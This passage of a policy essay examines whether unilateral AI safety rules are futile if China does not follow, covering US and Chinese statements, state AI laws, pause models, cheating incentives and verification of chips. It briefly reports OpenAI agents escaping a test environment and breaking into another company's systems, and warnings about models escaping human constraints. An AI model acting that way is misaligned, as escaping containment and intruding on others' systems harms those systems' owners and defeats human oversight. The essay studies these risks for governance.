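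The evidence on climate treaties conflicts. Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, compared countries that had ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol with countries that had not yet ratified it. They conclude that ratification reduced carbon dioxide emissions, but that the effect of the protocol's 2012 extension is unclear. The result is hard to interpret because Kyoto set binding targets only for developed countries, and most of the countries that ratified it had none. Another comparison of members with non-members found that climate treaties had failed.

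Böhmelt (2026), in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, tested whether meeting official goals helps the environment, using six international environmental organisations between 2008 and 2018. Countries had slightly cleaner air when the organisations working with them performed better. The predicted level of fine particles was about 26.3 with the worst performance and 25.5 with the best, a difference of 3 percent. Compliance seems to help, but a good compliance record is weak evidence of a large benefit.

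### Why the count isn't a base rate

Thirteen scores are too few to show that the futility claim gives good advice about a quarter of the time. Even if the cases were a random sample, three successes in thirteen would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between 5 and 54 percent. The scores also aren't independent, since two come from CFCs and two from American export controls of the 1990s.

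The sample isn't random, and enlarging it wouldn't fix that, because when opponents defeat a proposal by saying that rivals won't follow, nobody learns what the rivals would have done. Suppose governments consider 40 restrictions, and dropping the rule is the right advice for 20 of them. If politicians are good judges and drop 15 of those 20, along with 5 of the others, 20 rules remain. The advice was right for 5 of the remaining rules, so a historian would report a success rate of 25 percent when the true rate was 50 percent. If politicians are bad judges and drop 5 of the first group and 15 of the second, the historian would report 75 percent. Without a list of abandoned proposals, nobody can tell whether the reported rate is too high or too low.

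Governments also weaken rules instead of abandoning them. Umweltbundesamt attributes low carbon leakage partly to low carbon prices and to measures that protect industry from foreign competition. Governments adopted those measures because they feared leakage, so the low figures don't show how much leakage a high carbon price without protection would cause. The European Union has spared its banks the cost of the new trading rules while it waits for the United States, so nobody will find out how much business the banks would have lost.

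Well-documented cases are also unusual in their outcomes. People study the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded and Sweden's tax because it failed, while a rule with a modest effect may attract no research. In several of the cases, it is also hard to find anyone making the futility claim, so some of the scores are for an argument that few people made at the time.

Rivals' motives are also hard to separate. China now restricts both embryo editing and companies' use of personal data, but it had domestic reasons for each and might have done the same without any Western example. The behaviour test counts such a rule against the futility claim because the rival did adopt a restriction, but this does not show that the country that went first caused it.

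The United States was among the restraining countries in eleven of the thirteen scores. It has a huge market, the world's main currency and companies that others can't easily replace, so it can often make foreigners comply, or manage without their compliance, which few other governments can do. Hemmerlé and colleagues found that small open economies suffer much more leakage, so for a small country thinking of acting alone, Sweden's row of the table is a better guide than the twelve above it.

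## What is said about China and AI rules, and what China has done

Despite their country's leverage over foreigners, American politicians often assume that China would refuse to match American limits on AI. They use this claim to argue against ordinary safety duties such as testing models and reporting accidents, against a slowdown by American companies alone, and against an international agreement to slow down. Each case needs its own answer, because a testing requirement may delay a company by a few weeks and be worth having whatever China does, while a long halt could make the company lose its lead.

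### What American politicians say

President Donald Trump has used the claim against ordinary safety duties. In November 2025 he wrote on social media that Congress should replace the states' AI laws with a single federal standard, because otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". The main state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) mostly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which is unlikely to slow them down much, though fifty different laws would be a nuisance.

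In May 2025 a New York Times columnist asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He worried that Americans would end up depending on Chinese AI. Three months earlier he had warned an AI summit in Paris against "excessive regulation". China signed the summit's nonbinding declaration on AI, and the United States refused to.

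Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made the claim on CNN on 13 September 2026, when he said that Congress could not impose a moratorium on AI because "China will overlap us". Murphy (2026) summarised this as a warning about regulation in general in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. But the longer quotation in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) is about a moratorium, and Johnson also wanted company leaders to meet with Congress and find "the right balance".

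Two days later Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves, but also that the country needed independent auditors and more transparency from developers, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another". So Johnson makes the futility claim against an American halt, but doesn't rule out ordinary requirements for AI companies or a bargain with China.

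The Trump administration has also restricted American models without waiting for China to do the same. In the summer of 2026, it made Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks and delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Officials evidently thought some restrictions were worthwhile despite their drawbacks.

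### What the AI companies say

At the start of 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a stronger version of the claim than any of these politicians had. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because AI was too valuable to them and nobody could enforce a deal.

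Amodei didn't extend this argument to ordinary safety duties. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that outside experts test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that failed, as an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. The proposal didn't depend on China adopting the same measures.

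Anthropic also became more hopeful about an agreement. In June it called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai explains the reasoning: a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer, so the leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop together and be able to verify that the others had. The centre concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part.

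On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signatories passed 1,300 within a week, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of that automation, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

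The signatories therefore accepted that acting alone would be futile and treated this as a reason to prepare an agreement. Johnson and Vance accept the same premise but treat it as a reason to keep going. Commerce Department officials and American negotiators split in much the same way over CFCs in 1987.

The statement is limited evidence of what the industry wants. By one count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that reprints the text, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff, although many of those who didn't sign aren't researchers. The same post quotes Nate Soares, a longtime advocate of stopping AI development, who complained that the wording played down the danger. OpenAI helped write the statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.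 Like DuPont in 1986, the companies asked for limits that would also bind their competitors.

### The commitments of September 2026

Pressure on the companies grew after OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI paused part of its frontier model work, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the laboratories to agree on a common pace, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

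On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it within hours. Trump, by contrast, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the risks, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Anthropic firmly committed only to giving independent evaluators permanent access to its offices and computers, much like its own employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). This commitment was narrower than the headlines suggested. Outside inspectors could one day help to verify a slowdown, but their access doesn't slow AI development by itself.

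For everything else, Amodei wanted others to act too. Laboratories in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits to the pace of development, with their governments' help. Democracies would then seek deals with authoritarian governments. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to agree on. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. But he argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up "relatively little strategic advantage", and compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down.

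Both companies have since slowed down a little without China. In essays of 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks while it improved security, and Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). The delays show that a leading company can slow down somewhat on its own, but they are too short to show what would happen if American companies stopped for a year.

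### Critics of the claim

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that countries gain little by giving up safety rules to stay ahead, because AI capabilities spread quickly. He notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in about a year.

The small gap also supports the opposing argument, though, because a country only months ahead could lose its lead during a fairly short pause. Abiri's argument is therefore stronger as a case for keeping ordinary safety duties, which take little time, than as a case for a long American slowdown.

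*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of Amodei, questions why a Chinese lead would be so harmful. It argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people and doesn't show that the government threatens other countries. This matters because the case against restraint is much stronger if a rival's gain is a loss for one's own country. But a government can reasonably worry about a rival's military power even if the rival hasn't attacked anyone lately.

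Some Chinese commentators claim that Americans won't comply. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that "No company will actually slow down" and said that each wants the others to do so. Ma suspected that American companies were trying to stop Chinese ones from catching up.

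His suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's September essay also called for tighter chip controls. In May, Anthropic had argued that the United States would have the best chance of engaging China on safety if it kept its lead in computing power. A larger lead might give American negotiators more leverage, but it would also give China a reason to see any agreement as a way to keep China behind.

The coalition that Amodei proposed in June has a similar problem. Members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, and countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. This resembles the trade clause in the Montreal Protocol, but that treaty only required members to give up certain chemicals. Amodei's coalition would also require members to reject AI-powered repression, which the Chinese government is unlikely to accept, however worried it is about losing control of AI.

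### What China's rules restrain

China regulated AI services earlier than most countries and has enforced its rules.

| Subject | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register influential algorithms with the government; let users turn off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Label realistic fakes; check users' identities |
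| Generative AI | August 2023 | Assess and register influential public services; use lawful training data; block banned content |
| Labels for AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden markers |

Much of this restrains political speech. The rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that might undermine the state. A technical standard of February 2024 sets out how companies should test for compliance. It lists 31 risks, beginning with political ones but also including discrimination and privacy violations. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and answer at least 95 percent of a set of permitted ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

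These rules have delayed Chinese companies. Baidu, a large search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after the government approved it. ChatGPT had been available elsewhere since November 2022. The Chinese government was willing to hold back a leading Chinese company for five months while an American competitor gained users.

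Enforcement has continued since then. In 2023 police in Gansu province cited the rules on synthetic media when they detained a man who had used ChatGPT to write false reports of a train crash. In June 2025 the internet regulator said it had acted against more than 3,500 apps and other AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse.

But the 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies and laboratories that don't offer a service to the Chinese public. A company can train a very powerful model, and use it internally to design the next one, without registering it under those rules. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" worry most about this kind of automated research. Chinese companies can also publish models abroad for anyone to download.

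So the futility claim is weak when Americans use it against ordinary safety duties, such as a legal requirement to test models before release. Chinese companies already test their models before releasing them in China, although mainly for different dangers.

### Official warnings and personal opinions

Chinese officials, Party writers and professors have said very different things about AI safety, and Western reports sometimes treat them all as speaking for China.

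| Statement or rule | Standing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI | Binding regulations | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Official guidance | None, because it is voluntary |
| Foreign Ministry's reply to calls for a slowdown, September 2026 | Official statement | Nothing to enforce |
| Plan to speed up AI legislation, November 2026 | Official plan | None yet |
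| *Qiushi* essay on loss of control, November 2026 | Party journal | Nothing to enforce |
| Promise to keep AI "always under human control", November 2026 | Official account of a meeting | None known |
| Remarks by Gao Wen and others in Hong Kong, December 2026 | Personal views | Nothing to enforce |

The Foreign Ministry's reply shows how official statements and commentary can get mixed up. Faisal reports that the ministry dismissed the September proposals as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy. Qi quotes the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good global governance, and reports that he called for the open development of AI for everyone's benefit. In Qi's article, the accusation about American supremacy came from commentators. Guo did not sound keen on a slowdown, but he didn't rule out an agreement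 on safety.

The legislation could matter more than the statements. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up work on AI laws and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That could include training, which the 2023 rules on generative AI mostly don't cover unless a company offers the model to the public. But China has announced such plans before. A general AI law was on the cabinet's legislative programme in 2023 and 2024, but not in 2025.

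Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that explosive growth in AI's intelligence could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calling this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The Party wouldn't let its main journal print such a warning if it considered the idea absurd, but the essay doesn't commit anyone to any action.

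### The talks between Trump and Xi

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could be useful even without any limits on AI, since each government would want to know whether a cyberattack came from the other or from an escaped AI system.

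The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't say what these were, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

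Two years earlier, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. This was easy to promise because neither country was planning to let a computer launch its missiles. The agreement that Bessent described would cover many more decisions and could require both armies to give something up, which may be why nobody has published a text. Without one, outsiders can't check whether either government is keeping its promise.

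### "Development is paramount"

Gao Wen gave the clearest Chinese rejection of a slowdown on 2 December 2026, at a forum in Hong Kong organised by three universities. Gao directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on a national committee that advises the government on AI. He said that "Development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another", according to Faisal's summary of a South China Morning Post report.

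Gao's opinion is worth knowing because of his advisory role, but he was speaking on a university panel and did not announce a policy. Xie's (2026) report on the forum for the state news agency Xinhua, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, doesn't mention Gao's remarks. Xie quotes the chairman of the host university's council, who said the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do.

Gao would still restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own goals, which could include an AI that designs its successors without much human help. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to a few company heads deciding how fast the technology should develop. But he proposed regulating AI like civil aviation, the comparison Amodei had used in June. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the panel, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model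 was about to break through its limits.

The Chinese and American experts were therefore closer on which systems are dangerous than on whether to slow down.

### Would China accept a costly restriction?

The Chinese government has shown that it can make AI companies obey, and that it will let them lose time and money for a purpose it cares about. It held back Ernie Bot to keep control over information, and it has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips they wanted because it seeks independence from foreign suppliers. Downs and colleagues would count these as easy cases, since nobody had to persuade China to act. There is no example yet of China giving up a valuable AI capability because of a danger it shares with other countries.

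China has reasons to accept some limits on AI and refuse others. It would probably refuse a complete freeze, which would leave it behind because it has much less computing power than the United States. A limit on only the largest training runs would restrict American companies first and might suit China well. China's ruling party also values control highly, so it has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody can control.

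Verification would be difficult, but it has a precedent. China already lets international inspectors into its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though AI labs hold secrets that both governments guard more closely.

People who say China would never agree to a slowdown may be right, but neither government has publicly offered the other a specific limit on frontier AI to accept or refuse. The planned Chinese law will be an early test. If it covers the training of powerful models and their use inside companies, it will be much stronger evidence of restraint than anything China has adopted so far. If it covers only public services, Chinese developers could still build the systems that the *Qiushi* essay warns about.

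## What the past cases suggest for AI safety rules

The past cases suggest asking whether each AI safety rule is worth having if rivals refuse to follow it, and whether whoever makes it has any leverage over those rivals. A law that makes American companies test their AI models does not require China to do anything, but a joint pause would fail unless China took part. Conditions for selling AI in a large market and a pause by one country alone fall between these two cases.

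### Disclosure and testing duties

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois also requires independent audits.

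California's SB 53 is partly a way of gathering evidence. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait, so the law first makes companies disclose what they know about the dangers. California doesn't set a safety standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

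The closest past case is the American guidelines on genetic engineering. Those precautions protected the laboratory's own town whatever foreigners did, and regulators relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. But the guidelines may have set research back by two or three years, a delay that biologists could tolerate but that would erase an AI company's lead of a few months. The futility claim would hold for AI only if the duties made American companies lose their lead, and if losing it were worse than the accidents the duties prevent.

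### What the duties cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety rules. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which is at most 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more it would take to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits. If America can train a model ten times as large as China's best, these costs, about 2 percent in total, would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

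In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan replies that this works only if safety staff can do their job without slowing anyone else down. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but he says it burdens the business by far more than 2.5 percent. He also worries that compliance work will deter talented researchers and that regulations tend to grow. But he supports some of the duties, including protection for whistleblowers.

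Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. On that basis, a 2 percent increase in costs would shorten the lead by roughly three to six days. If the true increase were ten times as large, it would shorten the lead by one or two months.

However, Krishnan's objection is about speed, and the delay from a slowdown accumulates. If the duties made American development 5 percent slower and China's pace didn't change, a six-month lead would last ten years. If they made it 20 percent slower, the lead would last two and a half years. Krishnan doesn't estimate the slowdown, and his Facebook example doesn't measure one.

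There is some reason to think that frontier AI laws place only a small burden on the companies that comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws, notes that the leading companies had already voluntarily adopted many of the measures they require. The heavier proposals failed, including a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Even AEI, a think tank wary of regulation, supports the lighter approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

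So the futility claim is a weak objection to the current duties. It could become stronger if the states add approval procedures that delay each new model by months. A single federal standard could reduce the burden of complying with several laws, and the three states have prepared for one. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own, if the state approves the federal rule.

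### Conditions for selling AI in Europe

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act also covers more kinds of harm than the American laws, including violations of fundamental rights.

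The closest past case is European data protection law, which worked because foreign companies wanted European customers. The AI Act has one advantage over that law, because AI companies don't want to train a frontier model twice, while a social network can apply different privacy settings in different countries at little cost. So a company that makes its model safer for Europe will probably sell the safer model everywhere.

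But data protection law could succeed even if foreign companies ignored it outside Europe, because it was meant to protect people in Europe. A terrorist could use an AI model never sold in Europe to design a virus that spreads there. In this respect AI is more like CFCs, which did the same harm wherever people released them. The futility claim would hold if the most dangerous systems came from developers who don't need European customers, or if companies used those systems only inside their own laboratories. European regulators have been able to do little, for example, about Clearview AI, which has no business in Europe.

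The European and American rules are similar, but CSIS thinks the influence of Europe's market on other governments is probably not the main reason. President Biden's 2023 order on AI introduced a computing threshold that negotiators on both sides of the Atlantic then used as a reference, and the same companies and experts advised both sides. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported the failed Californian bill and then helped write the EU's code of practice. Rules on genetic engineering also spread among countries whose scientists already agreed with one another, so their spread is weak evidence of what a reluctant government would accept.

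### A pause by one country

A country that paused frontier AI alone would give up something valuable that a rival could take, much as the United States did when it banned foreign bribery. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, which supports mandatory transparency, has said a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The United States also gave up biological weapons alone, but they were worth very little to it.

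AI may differ from bribery in one important way. When an American company stopped paying bribes, its competitors could win more contracts. When a leading AI laboratory stops, its competitors lose someone to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this into a model of two countries, a leader and a follower:

follower's progress per month = its own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

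The last term is diffusion, which is what the follower learns from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the leader is 100 units ahead when it stops, and the follower, six months behind, is advancing at 16.7 units a month, about 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. When the gap has shrunk to 50 units, diffusion supplies only 6.6 units a month, and near the end it supplies almost nothing. The follower therefore takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

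This example holds the follower's own research constant. In Gan's full model, research speeds up over time, and diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculated it by working out how much diffusion would make the six-month lag consistent with the 12-month catch-up time in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

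In this dangerous scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. But this assumes that whichever country finishes first can stop the other's AI from causing a disaster. Without that assumption, the same pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The futility claim would then be right about the pause's effect, because the follower's AI would cancel nearly all of the benefit.

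Some domestic rules make things worse in the model. One slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. This makes the leader's own AI safer, but most of the delay comes near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. The rule is self-defeating because it raises the overall risk from 80 to 97 percent.

The claim would hold for a one-country pause if the pause lasted longer than the follower needed to catch up, or if the leader couldn't contain the follower's AI afterwards. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is far shorter than the follower would need. A government could also make catching up take longer. In the model, halving diffusion adds about three months to the catch-up time, more than twice as much as halving the growth of the follower's research capacity does. That supports Alexander's argument that safety laws could help America's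 lead, since SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft.

### A verified pause by the United States and China

The closest precedents for a joint pause are the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. But substitutes for CFCs existed, and the United States had mostly decided to destroy its chemical weapons anyway. A pause would ask both countries to give up something they badly want. Downs and colleagues would expect such a demanding agreement to need strong enforcement.

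Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other waits gets 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, and both get 1. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

(chance of detection × 1) + (chance of escaping detection × 3.2) ≤ 2.5

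A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, which is encouraging for negotiators. However, anyone who cheated anyway would still escape detection about two times in three.

Inspection gets harder the longer a pause lasts. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and closes the same gap faster, so inspectors have less time to find it and need to monitor more intensively.

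| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

In the model, each country gains 1.5 from the agreement before paying for monitoring. After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than 1.5, so neither country would agree to continue.

The precise date means little because Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs, the monitoring cost, and the time the follower has to respond if the leader cheats (12 months). Halving the monitoring cost extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, the limit falls to month 10.9. With the scenario's own risks, which are much higher than the chosen ones, an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.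 Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart.

The more durable finding is that a pause becomes harder to police as chips accumulate. Negotiators could limit the chips too, since even fewer companies make advanced AI chips than made CFCs. In the model, if a follower's research capacity stopped growing, it would need as long to catch up in the second year as in the first.

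A joint pause would be futile if China refused to sign. It would also be futile if China could cheat for long enough to gain a decisive lead and the United States ended up worse off than in an open race.

### Would either country want to cheat?

Gan assumes that each country would most like to advance while the other waits. Several other papers question this, because a country that builds an AI it can't control may destroy itself along with its rival.

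Roussel and colleagues compare the prize for winning a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with the cost of losing control of it. They assume that racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. In a simplified version of their argument, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and two countries that make the same choice have equal chances. A country that races against a paused rival always wins unless catastrophe strikes. If catastrophe costs C, then

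expected result of breaking a joint pause = 0.85 − 0.15 × C

Keeping to the pause has a payoff of 0.5, so a government gains by cheating only if C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of victory, is below about 2.3. A government that puts C at 3 should therefore keep its word if its rival does. The choice is a stag hunt, though, because a government whose rival is racing anyway faces the same danger whatever it does and might as well race too.

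Their full model includes other possibilities. If catastrophe seems bad enough, both countries pause without any assurance. If they are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear AI, both race. The leading country may also pause while a desperate follower carries on. The paper concedes that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited" but argues that it is growing as experts and the public become more worried. Opinion polls are weak evidence that it is growing, since the model depends on what governments believe.

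In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want to race to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army, a rival might attack data centres to stop it from being built. Losing control of such a system would be as dangerous as losing a war, and whoever did control it could overthrow democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would prefer joint restraint and would race only if they expected others to. The argument is less persuasive to someone who expects AI to bring large but ordinary economic and military advantages.

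Gan's figures show how much the incentive to cheat depends on a government's estimate of the danger. He assumes that a country advancing alone runs a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If it believed the risk was above 34 percent, it would gain less from cheating than from the joint pause, even without monitoring. So people who want China to accept a pause have good reason to share evidence of the dangers with Chinese officials. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American racing could provoke it to start.

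### What inspectors could see

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with the chips. Using existing technology, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a quick answer can't come from far away. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answer, so the chips would need better protection against tampering.

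Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could rerun parts of that work to check it. But both governments would have to trust the computers doing the checking. Another method is to restrict the connections between small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer customers' questions, because that takes little communication with other groups, but it couldn't efficiently join thousands of others to train a large model.

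| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Tonnes of agent, munitions, factories | Very little, because a small culture can regrow | Chips and data centres |
| What they struggle to tell apart | Banned production and ordinary chemistry | Weapons work and vaccine work | Training a new model and serving customers |

AI is therefore like chemical weapons in what inspectors can count, but closer to biological weapons in how hard it is to tell what a site is for. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They say verification has worked for weapons that were easy to distinguish from civilian technology and not integrated with the economy, and that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That seems doubtful for companies that develop their next model on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. Rendall and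 colleagues also warn that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong.

Secret sites are another problem. Developers are learning to train one model across several data centres, so inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought enough chips into China by the end of 2025 for more than a hundred such sites. China could declare those chips when it joined an agreement, but the United States would have no reliable list to check the declaration against.

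Scher and Thiergart think that governments could verify many agreements soon if they wanted to, because physical access can make up for missing technology. Inspectors could also interview staff, and whistleblowers could report violations. Most less intrusive methods need years of research, but governments could begin that work before they agree on anything, and some of it would also help them enforce their own laws and stop smuggling.

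### Why AI may break the pattern

The best reason to expect the futility claim to be right more often about AI than it was in the past is that AI develops quickly. Rivals in the count had ten years to follow, and the treaty on foreign bribery took twenty. If a six-month lead can decide who controls the most powerful AI, a rival that adopts the same rule five years later has complied too late. Most of the earlier mistakes were also reversible. Sweden repealed its tax and recovered much of the lost trading, but a country might never recover from letting a hostile government reach superintelligence first.

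AI could also be harder to restrain than CFCs or satellites because a stolen or published model can spread as easily as encryption software did. Better training methods may also let developers build a dangerous model with fewer chips, which would weaken rules based on computing power.

Other features of AI count against the claim. Sweden's tax on trading did London brokers no harm, but an uncontrollable AI could harm the country that built it as much as any other. A rival that believes in the danger therefore has its own reason to be cautious. And if followers learn most of what they know from the leader, a pause by the leader slows them down too. In the terms of the first section, leakage would be negative, at least until the followers caught up.

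The United States and its allies also control the supply of advanced chips, which gives them more leverage over a rival than governments had under most of the past rules. They could offer chips in return for inspections, or withhold them from a country that refused. If Chinese factories catch up in the 2030s, that offer will be worth much less.
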